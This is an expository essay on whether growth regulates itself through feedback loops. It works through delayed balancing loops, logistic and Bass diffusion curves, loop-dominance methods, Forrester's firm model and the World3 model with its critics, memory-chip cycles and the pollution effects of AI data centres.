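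Memory chip makers were wary of expanding at first. The Korea Herald quotes an industry forecast that DRAM capacity will grow only about 4.8 per cent a year to 2030, and an analyst who warns that aggressive expansion now could cause oversupply in 2028. But The Korea Herald's *Memory giants race to expand AI chip capacity* gives a forecast of about 200 trillion won of investment across the industry this year, with little new capacity before the second half of 2027. Bloomberg Government's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026) puts Micron's planned spending for fiscal 2026 above $25 billion, more than three times the 2023 figure. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, reports that investors have also begun to worry about 2028.

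DRAM contract prices are already rising more slowly. ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026) gives increases of about 80 per cent for the second quarter and 40 per cent for the third, with 20 per cent expected for the fourth. Prices are still going up, so the slowdown isn't a sign of a glut yet. Part of it comes from price caps in long-term contracts.

The history roughly fits the delayed loop, but it isn't a test of the thresholds. With a fixed three-year delay, a steady cycle would take twelve years, with six years from the peak of a shortage to the peak of the next glut. The shortage of 2006 became a glut within about a year. Upgrades to existing plants, which take months, may explain part of the difference. Vista, the financial crisis and the AI boom also changed demand from outside the loop, and Lee finds no regular period in the cycle.

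### When growth regulates itself

Growth regulates itself when it strengthens a balancing loop that slows it. To slow growth, the loop has to cancel a rising share of it as the stock grows. Wear is a balancing loop, but it can fail to do this. If each year a tenth of the units wear out and each unit leads to 0.5 new installations, scrapping always cancels a fifth of installations, and the base keeps growing at a rate of 0.4 a year. In the faster case from earlier, with p = 1.5, scrapping cancels a fifth of installations when the base is 1 unit and only 2 per cent when it is 100.

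It also matters whether the brake lies inside the model's boundary, meaning that the model calculates it from its own stocks rather than taking it as an input set by the modeller.

A wall that stops a car meets neither condition. It does nothing to the car until impact, however fast the car is going. The equivalent for a technology would be a fixed legal cap of 1,000 units that nobody anticipates. The base would grow at 0.5 a year whether it had 10 units or 999, then stop growing at 1,000. If the driver sees the wall and brakes, that is a balancing loop, but it runs through the driver, so the model must include the driver.

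A resource that becomes scarcer with use is the clearest case of self-regulation. Suppose each unit needs a rare metal, and miners dig up the easiest ore first. Installing more units therefore raises the metal's price, which slows further installation. This constraint is inside the model's boundary if the model has a stock of ore that installation drains, but outside it if the modeller enters a rising metal price for each year.

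Rising prices can also restrain demand, but the memory market shows two complications. High prices discourage buyers within months, but they also pay for new plants that will later bring prices down. Growth in demand therefore strengthens the restraint at first and later helps to remove it. High prices can also reduce demand for products other than those causing the shortage. The Korea Herald cites forecasts that smartphone shipments will fall 12.9 per cent in 2026 and PC shipments 11.3 per cent because memory is so expensive. Meanwhile, the cloud companies whose demand caused the shortage have accepted higher prices to secure their supply, Evertiq reports. The claim that rising prices will slow AI therefore needs evidence of an effect on AI itself, beyond the effect on phones and PCs.

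A regulator who acts after an accident is harder to classify. If accidents become more frequent as the base grows, and each one leads to stricter rules, then growth strengthens the restraint on itself, but not if the regulator would have acted on that date anyway. The delay also matters, because at a growth rate of 0.5 a year the base grows about 4.5-fold in the three years that an inquiry and a new law might take. *A Delayed Generalized Lotka–Volterra Model for Threshold Instability and Structural Recognition* (2026) derives the same π/2 limit as above and applies it to institutions, whose corrections may stop stabilising a society if they come too late. This application interprets an equation without measuring how strongly any real regulator reacts, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

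### How the boundary can decide the answer

Meadows suggests asking of any model, "What is driving the driving factors?" In one of her population scenarios, the birth rate falls until it equals the death rate in 2035, and the population levels off. She entered the falling birth rate as an input, so nothing about the population caused the leveling off. In a larger model, population could affect the economy, which could affect how many children people have. That model might produce the same curve, but feedback within it would cause the slowdown.

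The same thing can happen with an installed base of x units whose growth rate is 0.5 − 0.0005·x. Each added unit slows growth a little, and the base levels off at 1,000 units. A second model can replace the formula with a timetable of the growth rates from the first. Both models produce the same curve, but growth regulates itself only in the first, where the growth rate depends on the size of the base.

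The two models give different results only when conditions change. If both start with half a unit instead of one, the base in the model with the formula still levels off at 1,000, about 1.4 years later. In the model with the timetable, growth slows on the same dates as before, and the base levels off at 500. Self-regulation is therefore a claim about what would have happened under different conditions, so nobody can infer it from a single S-shaped curve, however good the fit.

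The opposite mistake is to draw the boundary so widely that everything counts as self-regulation. If the model includes voters, courts and regulators, a ban on a technology can be self-regulation, provided that the technology's growth provoked the ban. That may be a reasonable way to model a society, but then "the technology will regulate itself" can't be a reason for regulators to do nothing, because the forecast depends on them doing something. People who make the claim should say where their boundary is before the slowdown happens, because otherwise they can redraw it afterwards to include whatever caused the slowdown.

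### Self-regulated growth can still do damage

The definition of a balancing loop does not require it to slow growth gently. The memory chip market has corrected every shortage and glut so far, but the correction in 2008 and 2009 involved idle factories and a bankruptcy. A delay can also let growth go well past its limit before the loop slows it.

A balancing loop can also settle at a level that nobody would choose. A thermostat set to 40°C regulates a room just as well as one set to 18°C. Sometimes the harm itself is what slows the growth. An epidemic, for example, slows without outside intervention as it runs out of people to infect. In the simplest model where nobody recovers, the rate of new infections starts to fall once half the population is infected, but the disease keeps spreading until it has infected nearly everyone.

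## How growth levels off

The epidemic in which nobody recovers is an example of what modellers call a limits-to-growth structure (not to be confused with the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*), in which a reinforcing loop is coupled to a balancing loop that strengthens as the system nears a ceiling. The ceiling, which ecologists call carrying capacity, is the level at which growth would stop under present conditions. The usual result is S-shaped growth, which is nearly exponential at first, then slows and levels off.

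### The logistic curve

Suppose the technology in the running example is only useful at 100 sites. While almost every site is empty, each unit still leads to 0.5 new installations a year. Once 30 sites have a unit, though, 30 per cent of the people who might have copied a neighbour already own one. The simplest way to include this is to multiply the flow by the share of sites still empty:

dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K)

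Here K is the ceiling, 100 units, and r is still 0.5 a year. This is the logistic equation.

The easiest way to solve it is to follow the ratio of filled sites to empty ones, g = x/(K − x). Differentiating gives dg/dt = K/(K − x)² × dx/dt, and putting in the logistic flow leaves dg/dt = r·g. So the ratio grows exponentially forever, even while the base levels off. It starts at 1/99, and converting it back into units gives

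x = 100/(1 + 99·e^(−0.5t))

The base reaches 50 units when the ratio is 1, which happens after ln(99)/0.5 years, or about 9.2.

| Year | Base (units) | Base without a ceiling | Installations a year | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 49.5% |
| 4 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 3.2 | 46.5% |
| 8 | 35.5 | 54.6 | 11.5 | 32.2% |
| 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 12.5 | 25% |
| 12 | 80.3 | 403 | 7.9 | 9.9% |
| 16 | 96.8 | 2,981 | 1.6 | 1.6% |
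| 20 | 99.6 | 22,026 | 0.2 | 0.2% |

The percentage growth rate falls from the first day, but yearly installations keep rising until year 9.2. Whether growth has slowed in year 8 therefore depends on which of the two is used to measure it.

Growth speeds up at first and then slows because the reinforcing term grows in proportion to the base, while the balancing term grows with its square. Multiplied out, the flow is 0.5·x − 0.005·x², where the first term belongs to the reinforcing loop and the second to the balancing loop. One extra unit always adds 0.5 to the flow through the first term. Through the second it subtracts about 0.01·x, which is 0.1 when the base is 10 units, 0.5 when it is 50 and 0.8 when it is 80. A larger base therefore speeds up installation below 50 units and slows it down above 50, even though r, K and the form of both loops stay the same.

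A ceiling can also stop growth that would otherwise become infinite. With the earlier, stronger reinforcing loop, whose flow was 0.5·x^1.5, the base became infinite after four years. Multiplying that flow by the share of empty sites gives an S-shaped curve instead, with growth fastest at 60 units, after about 3.9 years. A year before that point the base has only about 10 units, and about half a year after it the base has 95. Growth that levels off can therefore still be fast, and its ceiling can be hard to foresee.

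### People who copy other people

The best-known application of the S-shaped curve to technology comes from marketing. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, assumed that the timing of a consumer's first purchase depends on how many people have already bought the product. If F is the share of eventual buyers who have adopted it, then

dF/dt = (p + q·F)(1 − F)

In this equation, p is the rate at which people adopt for reasons of their own, such as liking new gadgets, and is unrelated to the exponent p used earlier. The coefficient q measures how strongly people imitate earlier buyers. When p = 0, the equation is logistic, with r equal to q. When p is positive, adoption can start without any earlier buyers, whereas logistic growth needs an initial unit.

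With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year, adoption starts at 3 per cent of the market a year. The right-hand side multiplies out to p + (q − p)·F − q·F², which is largest when F = (q − p)/2q, or 46 per cent. Adoption reaches this peak after ln(q/p)/(p + q), or about 6.2 years, when it is running at 11 per cent of the market a year. After ten years, 81 per cent have adopted. The peak comes a little before the halfway point because fewer people buy for their own reasons each year. If q were smaller than p, sales would be highest on the first day.

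Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables and reports that it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well. *Diffusion of New Products*, a later review, describes the pattern as repeating across many products and countries, so the evidence goes beyond a single lucky fit. But Steffens and Murthy find that first-purchase sales with two peaks occur "quite frequently", and the basic model cannot produce two peaks. The evidence also has a selection problem, because products that never caught on seldom leave a long sales record to fit.

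Bass's model, which he used to make a long-range forecast for colour television, covers only first purchases. A household can buy its first colour set only once, so first purchases have to peak and decline. Total sales don't have to, because people also replace old sets and buy second ones. A manufacturer who used the curve to plan factories would need a separate estimate for replacements and second sets. Rising total sales also wouldn't prove that the spread of colour television was still speeding up.

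### Measuring which loop dominates

Loop dominance means which loop, at a given moment, does most to determine how a stock is changing, but Meadows and Richardson apply the term differently. In *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo*, Meadows describes a population in which the birth loop dominates until births fall to the level of deaths, when neither loop dominates. By that usage, the reinforcing loop would dominate the installed base up to 100 units. Richardson, whom Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein (2019) quote in *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter*, puts the shift in a logistic model at half the maximum, or 50 units. The two differ because Meadows compares the size of the flows, which determines whether the stock rises, while Richardson asks how a slightly larger stock would change the net flow, which determines whether growth speeds up.

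#### Switching a loop off

In *A Behavioral Approach to Feedback Loop Dominance Analysis* (1999), David Ford replaces the modeller's judgment about which loop dominates with an experiment. He sorts a variable's behaviour into three patterns according to the size of its rate of change, ignoring direction: linear if the size is constant, exponential if it is rising, and logarithmic if it is falling. The modeller picks a variable and a period in which it shows only one pattern, switches off one loop, and runs the model again. If the pattern changes, that loop dominated the variable in that period. The modeller then switches the loop back on and tests the next one.

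For the installed base, switching off the balancing loop means treating every site as empty. Before year 9.2, yearly installations still rise without that loop, so it does not dominate. Switching off the reinforcing loop means holding constant the number of units that prompt new sales. Installations then fall as the sites fill up, so the reinforcing loop dominates in this period. After year 9.2 the results are reversed, and the balancing loop dominates. Both findings agree with Richardson.

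More than one loop can dominate at once. In Ford's example, a project starts with a tenth of its work available, and each finished task releases another, as when a building's lower floors must be finished before the higher ones. Finishing tasks therefore drives two loops, one that releases work and one that uses it up. With both loops active, progress is linear for 27 days and then slows. If all the work is available from the start, leaving nothing to release, progress slows throughout. If the loop that uses up work is switched off instead, progress accelerates for seven days and is then linear. Ford concludes that both loops dominate for the first seven days, the loop that releases work dominates alone until day 27, and the loop that uses it up dominates after that.

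The result for the middle period looks unreliable. The 27 days imply that a task takes three days, and with that value the altered run has released all its work by day 7. Its progress is linear from then on only because there is nothing left to release, and within about a day it has finished more work than the project contains. Ford warns that different ways of switching off a loop can give different answers. *The Ford Method* suggests trying a range of values for the variable that controls the loop instead of a single constant.

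A more basic problem is that some models have too many feedback loops to switch off one at a time. Urban Dynamics, a model of a city, has 43,722,744, according to *Finding the Loops that Matter* (2020).

#### Scoring every loop as the model runs

Loops that Matter, the method that Schoenberg and colleagues propose, scores a model's loops during an ordinary run, without changing the model. It first scores the links between variables. If z = 2x + y, and x rises from 5 to 7 while y rises from 4 to 5, then z rises from 14 to 19. The change in x alone would have raised z by 4 of those 5, so the link from x has a score of 4/5 and the link from y has a score of 1/5. A link that works in the opposite direction has a negative score. Multiplying the link scores round a loop gives the loop's score, and dividing that by the sum of the absolute values of all the loop scores gives the loop's share. A loop,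 or a group of loops, dominates if it accounts for at least half of the change.

The installed base grows each year by the number of units times the growth rate per unit. At 20 units, adding one more raises this yearly flow by 0.4 because there are more units, and lowers it by 0.1 because the growth rate per unit falls. The reinforcing loop therefore accounts for 80 per cent of the combined size of the two effects, and the balancing loop for 20 per cent. The balancing loop's share always equals the share of sites already filled.

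Schoenberg and colleagues tried this on a word-of-mouth version of the Bass model, with a million potential buyers and one initial adopter. The reinforcing loop's share fell from 51.2 to 48.8 per cent between years 9.5625 and 9.625, just as adoption peaked. The exact solution peaks at about 9.2 years, and most of the difference is due to the error in Euler's method. In a model of yeast that eventually dies from the alcohol it produces, they found the same four phases as an earlier analysis that used Ford's test. The two analyses disagreed only about whether one loop or two dominated the third phase.

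They think rewriting a model in an equivalent form is unlikely to change the ranking of its loops. The logistic curve is a counterexample, at least for this 2019 version of the method. If each unit always leads to 0.5 installations a year, and crowding makes owners scrap 0.005·x² units a year, the base follows the same curve. But the method scores separate inflows and outflows by their size, and at 50 units there are 25 installations and 12.5 scrappings a year. The reinforcing loop now has a 67 per cent share and stays dominant until 100 units, as in Meadows's usage. So a date for a shift in dominance means little unless the modeller also gives the equations and the definition of dominance. Richardson's definition is more useful for the claim that technological growth slows itself, because it identifies when growth stops speeding up.

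The method has two other weaknesses, which its authors acknowledge. At equilibrium nothing changes, so every score is zero, even if two powerful loops are holding the stock in place. The method also compares only loops, so it can mislead when something outside them drives the behaviour. The earlier model with a timetable of growth rates has only one loop, a reinforcing one, and it would get a share of 100 per cent even while the timetable was stopping growth.

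### A firm that limits itself

So far the limit on growth has been a fixed number of sites or buyers. In 1968 Forrester published a model of a firm whose growth stalls even though its market has no limit. According to O'Reilly's *A Conceptual Model of Market Growth and Capital Investment*, the model came out of Forrester's experience advising young technology firms around Boston.

Morecroft (1981) sets out the equations in *System Dynamics*. In the reinforcing loop, the firm spends a fixed share of its revenue on marketing, so more sales pay for more salespeople, who bring in more orders. In a balancing loop, customers wait longer when orders exceed production, and some of them don't buy. A second balancing loop should shorten the wait, because managers order more production capacity when the delivery delay exceeds the firm's goal. They respond only to the delay, and no one calculates how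 much capacity the market needs.

Morecroft first runs the parts separately, and they work. With unlimited capacity, orders and sales staff grow exponentially for all 80 months of the run. In another run, orders jump by 50 per cent in month 10, and the factory is filling them all by month 24. He then connects the parts, starting with a delivery delay of four months, twice the goal. The firm grows for 18 months, falters, and then declines.

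He made two changes for this last run, and both seem reasonable. Managers now base their delivery goal entirely on what the firm has achieved in the past. They are also cautious, so they divide the current delay by the goal, subtract 0.3, and expand only if the result is above 1. At the start, the delay is four months and the goal is two, so the result is 1.7 and they expand. But while deliveries are late, the goal drifts upwards. Once it reaches about 3.1 months, a four-month delay no longer leads to any expansion, although customers are waiting twice as long as the firm originally thought acceptable. If the goal drifts further, the same rule reduces capacity. Meanwhile, the reinforcing loop that made the firm grow now shrinks it, because the delay discourages orders, which cuts the marketing budget, and the firm then has fewer salespeople and gets even fewer orders.

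Morecroft describes this run as an extreme case, but it meets the definition of self-regulation because growth lengthened the delay that slowed it. An outsider who saw only the sales figures would probably think the market was saturated. But the limit is a decision rule, which managers can change. A textbook extract, O'Reilly's *Redesign of the Investment Policy*, proposes reversing their caution by having them approve more capacity than the factory asks for. Membrillo, Ritchie-Dunham and Garcia Madrid (1999), in *Applying System-Wide Discovery Analysis to the Market Growth model*, also recommend investing in capacity instead of pushing sales. They add that each department is doing its own job well, with the sales staff maximizing orders and the factory keeping its machines busy.

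Forecasts can limit a firm in a similar way. Lyneis (1998), in *Learning to Manage Growth*, explains that a company tends to make its sales forecast come true if it builds only enough capacity to meet it. If demand is higher, service gets worse until sales fall back to the predicted level. A forecast that growth will level off could therefore cause the levelling off. Lyneis had more than 50 teams of managers run a simulated high-tech company. On average, the teams that invested the most gained the most market share, though results varied widely among teams that spent similar amounts. The simulator's equations partly guarantee the average result, so this is better evidence about how managers behave than about how real markets respond.

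Firms can also expand too quickly. Langley, Paich and Sterman (1998), in *Explaining Capacity Overshoot and Price War*, write that this happens frequently in fast-growing markets, leaving companies with excess capacity when the market saturates and leading to price wars.

One firm's caution slows a whole technology only if its competitors are also cautious or can't expand quickly, as with the few large makers of memory chips. Otherwise, impatient customers can buy from a competitor.

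### What the equations take for granted

In both the logistic and Bass equations, the ceiling is constant, so growth cannot create new sites or new kinds of buyer. But a technology that becomes cheaper or gains new uses can raise its own ceiling, and the curve then levels off later and higher, or starts a second climb. In Forrester's firm, the effective limit fell because it depended on capacity that managers had allowed to shrink.

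The flow in these equations also responds immediately to the number of empty sites, so the base approaches 100 units without passing it. If installers instead work from an old count of empty sites, the logistic equation behaves near the ceiling like the delayed balancing loop from earlier, with k equal to r. The base overshoots if the count is old enough, and with a still older count the swings never die out. The same two loops can therefore produce a smooth S or a permanent cycle, and a diagram that omits the delay would look the same for both.

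Finally, the equation assumes that exceeding the limit does not lower it. If the base started at 150 units, it would shrink back to 100 and stay there, because the sites would be as good as before. That is reasonable for customers, who are still customers after a glut, but wrong for a pasture that too many sheep have grazed bare or for the yeast in its alcohol, where growth past the limit lowers the level that the survivors can sustain.

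## The World3 model and growth that overshoots

If the flow in the logistic equation responds late, the installed base can swing up and down forever. If overuse also lowers the ceiling, the base can disappear.

Suppose installers work from an old count of how many units there are:

dx/dt = r·x(t)·(1 − x(t − delay)/K)

As before, r is 0.5 a year, K is 100 units and the base starts at 1 unit. The count is also 1 unit for the years before the start. When the old count is above 100, the flow is negative, meaning owners remove units.

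| Delay | r × delay | First peak | Next low | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | – | Levels off at 100 |
| 2 years | 1 | 128 units, year 12.4 | 87 units, year 16.9 | Settles at 100 |
| 4 years | 2 | 293 units, year 13.5 | 7 units, year 20.4 | Keeps swinging between about 7 and 290, with 17.6 years from peak to peak |

The base peaks exactly one delay after it passes 100 units, because the count installers see takes that long to reach 100, the level at which the sites are full. With the four-year delay, the base passes 100 after 9.5 years. Installers then see a count of 15 units, so the base is still growing at 0.42 a year, almost as fast as at the start. With the two-year delay, they see a count of 53 units when the base passes 100, and the growth rate is down to 0.24.

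As in the simple delayed loop, the swings stop dying out once the delay exceeds 3.14 years. But here they don't widen forever, because owners remove a share of the existing units and the base can't fall below zero.

Faster growth has the same effect as a longer delay in information, so a base with a growth rate of 1 per year and a two-year delay would also peak at 293 units.

Now suppose that each unit above the ceiling makes half a site a year permanently unusable, and that installers' figures for both units and sites are two years old. The base still peaks at 128 units in year 12.4, because nobody has yet seen any damage, but by then only 73 sites are left. The last site is gone soon after year 14, and the last unit about two years later.

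Erosion adds a reinforcing loop, because losing sites leaves more units above the ceiling, and those units ruin more sites. If each excess unit ruins only a fifth of a site a year, installers cut back in time, and about two-thirds of the sites survive. In a natural example from *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows, Randers and colleagues, 1972), deer or goats without natural enemies often overgraze their range, which erodes the soil or destroys the plants they live on.

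### What World3 contains

World3 is the world model behind that book, which has sold 10 million copies. It grew out of a 1970 meeting of the Club of Rome, an informal group looking for new approaches to social and environmental problems. Forrester attended and sketched a model of the world economy and its environment on the flight home. *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012), an essay by Brian Hayes in American Scientist, recounts that this sketch became World2, and that Forrester's former student Dennis Meadows then assembled the team that built World3 for the club.

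The model has five sectors: population, industry, farming, nonrenewable resources and pollution. Two reinforcing loops make population and industry grow. More people have more children, and more factories produce more output, some of which goes into building factories. Deaths and machine wear directly oppose these loops.

The limits act through longer balancing loops. If population grows faster than the harvest, food per person falls and the death rate rises. As industry uses up the best ores, it has to put more of its capital into mining, which leaves less to invest. Pollution shortens lives and reduces harvests.

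Many of these effects come late. A baby takes about 15 years to reach childbearing age, and some carcinogens take up to 20 years to make people ill. *The Limits to Growth* points out that a population can keep growing for as long as 70 years after average fertility drops below replacement, because so many of its members are young. It compares the effect of delay to driving blindfolded on a passenger's instructions, where the only safe response is to slow down.

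To keep the model manageable, the team used one average population, one kind of long-lived pollution and one generalised resource that stood for all ores and fuels. They treated the runs as a guide to the general pattern of behaviour and left the vertical scales off the graphs. They compared this to throwing a ball into the air, where anyone can predict that the ball will come down, even without knowing how high it will go.

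In the standard run, people and economies continue to behave as they did between 1900 and 1970. The simulated population rises from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 3.5 billion in 1970, roughly as the actual population did. The team assumed that the resources left in 1970 would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use, which they considered optimistic. But if use grows at 4 per cent a year, a 250-year supply lasts 60 years.

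As mining takes more capital, investment falls behind wear and tear, and industry shrinks. Farming and health care shrink too, because they have come to depend on industrial products such as fertiliser and hospital equipment. Population keeps rising for a while, then falls as the death rate goes up. The team attached no meaning to the exact dates, but growth in the model ends well before 2100.

This is self-regulation by the definition used earlier, because growth uses up the resource whose scarcity then stops it, without outside intervention. World3 is therefore consistent with the claim that growth slows itself, but it contradicts the more comforting claim that growth slows early and gently enough for waiting to be safe.

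### One limit after another

To test the objection that technology will remove the limits, the team added improvements to the model one at a time. They doubled the resources from the start of the run and introduced the other changes in 1975.

| Improvements | What ended growth |
|---|---|
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, and recycling that cuts new material per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution |
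| The same, with pollution per unit of output also cut to a quarter | Food shortage |
| The same, with harvests per hectare also doubled | Pollution |
| Resources, recycling and pollution control, with perfect voluntary birth control instead of larger harvests | Food shortage, about 20 years later than without birth control |
| All of these together | Eroded farmland, resource depletion and pollution, at about the same time |

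Doubling the resources gained little time because use kept growing. If use grows 4 per cent a year, a supply that would last 500 years at a constant rate of use lasts 76 years, only 16 more than a 250-year supply. In the model, industry had by then grown large enough to release pollution faster than the environment could absorb it.

Pollution control averted that crisis, and population and industry grew well past their earlier peaks. Yields per hectare reached up to seven times the 1900 average, but farmland ran out because cities had taken over some of it and intensive farming had eroded more. In the model, capital then moved from industry into farming to grow more food, and this slowed investment. Food per person eventually fell to subsistence level, and deaths rose.

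With doubled harvests, average industrial output per person briefly came close to the American level of 1970. Each unit of output caused only a quarter as much pollution, but output soon quadrupled, so total pollution returned to its original level. At 4 per cent growth, output quadruples in 35 years.

Birth control had a limited effect because it prevented only unwanted births, and people in the model still wanted enough children for the population to grow.

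The installed base is the simplest example of this pattern. If an invention doubles the number of sites to 200, and overuse still ruins half a site a year, the base follows the same course about 1.4 years later. It overshoots by the same percentage and loses twice as many units.

Most of these technologies weakened a balancing loop and left the reinforcing loops unchanged. Only birth control acted on a reinforcing loop, and it slowed population growth without stopping it. The team concluded that relieving one limit lets growth continue to the next. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects technology both to remove limits and to slow down gently by itself, because the removed limit may be what would have slowed it. However, the conclusion depends on how the team represented technology. World3 had no single variable for it, and every improvement in these runs was a one-time change that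 the team chose and scheduled, while the growth it had to keep up with continued to compound.

### What stabilised the model

The team then tried to bring the reinforcing loops fully under control. They first held population constant from 1975 by making births equal deaths. Industry grew faster, used up the resources and collapsed. Holding industrial capital constant while population grew also failed. Stopping population growth in 1975 and capital growth in 1985 produced a stable world for a time, but it used resources quickly, and shortages eventually reduced industrial output.

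A lasting solution required limits on both population and industrial capital, along with most of the technology. In one successful run, population stopped growing in 1975 and industrial capital in 1990. Industry used a quarter as much new material per unit of output and caused a quarter as much pollution. People spent more on services and less on goods, and society put capital into food production even where it was uneconomic. Farmers restored the soil, and machines lasted longer. Average income was about three times the world average of the time, or half the American average.

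A less rigid version also worked. It replaced the fixed population with perfect birth control and an average desired family of two children, and it kept industrial output per person near its 1975 level. Population levelled off at a higher number than in the first version, with lower average living standards. But when the team introduced the same policies in 2000 instead of 1975, the model ran into food and resource shortages before 2100. During those 25 years it used about as many resources as the earlier version did in 125.

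The modellers imposed the policies that slowed growth in these runs, so the runs provide little evidence about whether people would adopt such policies unprompted. Many people have limited the size of their families unprompted, as the failure of von Foerster's population forecast showed, but nothing comparable has happened to the growth of industrial capital.

### Critics of the data

In *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973), the economist William Nordhaus criticized Forrester's World2, but the criticism also applies to World3. He complained that none of World2's 43 variables or 22 nonlinear relationships came from data or empirical studies. He also pointed to an equation in which doubling both the blast furnaces and the ore fields would quadruple pig iron output.

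In his main test, Nordhaus plotted birth rates in several countries against gross national product, next to a curve he labelled as Forrester's assumption. The data looked completely different from the curve.

In *The debate on World dynamics* (1974), Forrester, Low and Mass replied that Nordhaus had taken one equation out of the model and held everything else constant, including food per person, crowding and pollution. Those factors change with income, both in real countries and in the full model. When Forrester ran the whole model, birth rates fell with income much as they do in the data. The chemist Ugo Bardi describes the exchange in Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018) and sides firmly with Forrester. He adds that *The World Model Controversy* (2005) came to the same conclusion.

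The reply refutes that test. It is also a reason for caution about the blast furnaces, since an implausible equation can matter less when other parts of a model counteract it. But it doesn't answer the complaint about data, because many models would show births falling as incomes rise. Bardi argues that Newton, too, thought of his law of gravitation first and compared it with observations afterwards. That is a fair defence of guessing an equation, but Newton's guess then predicted the motions of planets very accurately, and World2 had passed no comparable test.

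Nordhaus (1992) returned to the subject after the World3 team published an update. By then, according to the quotations in Resilience, he accepted that the team had calibrated some equations to the available data. He also wrote that nobody, author or critic, had fully understood how the model behaved.

Hayes was better placed than most to judge that because he rewrote the whole program line by line. In American Scientist he counts about 150 equations, of which only 12 are for stocks and 21 for flows. Stock equations have to balance. The world's population, for example, can change only through births and deaths. Most of the other equations describe influences, such as the effect of health care on life expectancy, and they can take almost any form. More than 400 constants, table entries and starting values go into them.

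Hayes gives the example of life expectancy, which depends on food, health care, pollution and crowding. The modellers could have added the four effects or multiplied them. If they had added them, a total loss of health care would remove only its own contribution, whereas multiplying them would reduce life expectancy to zero. They chose multiplication and then restricted the result to between 20 and 80 years. Hayes points out that the model contains many such decisions that readers never see, though he doesn't say this one is wrong. He agrees with the book that exponential growth can't last, but considers the model "more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument".

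*Computational modelling and sustainable development* (Dawes, 2023) describes a similar choice in World2. A table in the model at most halves the death rate as living standards rise above their 1970 level, but doubles or triples it as they fall below that level. Forrester multiplied this effect by those of pollution, food and crowding as if they were independent. He recognised the problem and hoped that the model would stay out of extreme conditions. But the collapse that made the model famous is an extreme condition, so the model is least reliable there.

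The World3 team argued that feedback structure matters much more than exact numbers. They found that even fairly large changes in the inputs usually altered the timing of a collapse without preventing it. The technology runs, which changed important constants by factors of two to four, give this some support. But structure alone doesn't determine the outcome. In the installed-base example, the same loops led to total collapse when each excess unit ruined half a site a year, and to a smaller stable base when it ruined a fifth.

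### Technology that keeps improving

A group at the University of Sussex criticised how World3 treated technology. Their critique, *Thinking about the Future* (1973), was the first book from the university's Science Policy Research Unit and appeared outside Britain as *Models of Doom*, according to *Critical approaches to innovation and alternative policy models for innovation* (2025). They also accused the modellers of "computer fetishism", which Dawes explains as treating a computer model as more valid than the human assumptions it is built on.

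Their most important point was that technical progress is continuous. Small yearly improvements in resource discovery, recycling, pollution control and harvests can postpone collapse in the model indefinitely. For example, if output grows at 4 per cent a year and pollution per unit falls at 4 per cent a year, total pollution stays almost constant.

The MIT team didn't accept that such progress could go on forever at no cost. Their book had already given part of the answer, with figures for a beet-sugar factory cleaning up its waste water. Removing the first 30 per cent of the organic waste cost less than $1 a pound. Beyond 65 per cent, each additional pound cost more than $20, and at 95 per cent it cost $60. Steady progress of 4 per cent a year would have to overcome rising costs like these, and new equipment also takes time to spread. But the figures describe one factory using the methods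 of around 1970, and the Sussex group expected methods to improve.

Later versions of the model are more compatible with their view. *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model for Examining the Impact* (Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker, 2025) summarises a scenario called Comprehensive Technology, which starts with doubled resources and adds exceptionally fast technological development and adoption. The scenario reaches its limits much later, and the rising cost of technology eventually reduces industrial output, but there is no collapse. So the disagreement is about how fast technology can improve, at what cost and with what delay. The 1972 runs could not test this, because the modellers had chosen the size and date of each improvement in advance.

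### Comparing the runs with later data

Several researchers have since compared the model with what happened. Guliyeva and colleagues describe four such studies.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turner (2008) | Data for 1970–2000 against three scenarios | Closest to the standard run |
| Pasqualino and colleagues (2015) | Recalibration of the doubled-resources scenario with data for 1995–2012 | Less productive industry, larger services, and more food with less soil erosion than in the scenario |
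| Herrington (2021) | Data up to 2020 against four scenarios | Closest to the doubled-resources and Comprehensive Technology scenarios, furthest from the stabilised one |
| Nebel and colleagues (2024) | 35 variables adjusted to fit eight sets of data | Between the standard and doubled-resources runs, with a later and higher peak than the standard run and a collapse from resource depletion |

Guliyeva and colleagues conclude that results like these have largely overturned the early criticism. The results count against the view that World3 was mere invention, because a 1972 model that still roughly matches the data decades later has captured something about growth. But they fall far short of confirming the collapse it projects.

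Turner's data end in 2000, when the standard run was still mostly growing. A smooth S-shaped curve and a curve that overshoots can look almost the same at that stage. With the two-year delay, for example, the installed base has 45 units after eight years, compared with 36 with no delay, and someone who didn't know the exact growth rate could fit either curve to the early figures. *The Limits to Growth* treats each run as valid only until growth ends and collapse begins, because how people would behave after that was unknown.

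Herrington's two best-fitting scenarios lead to very different futures, one a severe collapse and the other a milder decline, and data up to 2020 are not enough to distinguish them. She warns that the milder scenario may be too optimistic about technology.

Nebel and colleagues adjusted 35 variables, which was bound to bring the model closer to the eight data series, so the good fit is weak evidence for its structure. It is more interesting that the refitted model still collapses, but it keeps World3's feedback loops, including those that turn depletion into collapse. Pasqualino and colleagues' results point away from collapse on two important loops, since food production that harms the soil less and a shift towards services both relieve pressure on the limits.

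### Adding AI to the model

Guliyeva and colleagues also asked whether World3 could represent the environmental effects of computing. They added AI data centres to the 2004 version as a third source of long-lived pollution, alongside industry and farming. The model assigns a share of world industrial output to AI, then multiplies it by factors for carbon emissions and electronic waste. Both factors fall as computers become more efficient and recycling improves, but only down to a minimum.

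They ran the model from 1900 to 2100 in half-year steps, with and without the addition.

| Year | Extra long-lived pollution with AI |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.9% |
| 2040 | 3.8% |
| 2060 | 21.7% |
| 2080 | 37.3% |
| 2100 | 45.4% |

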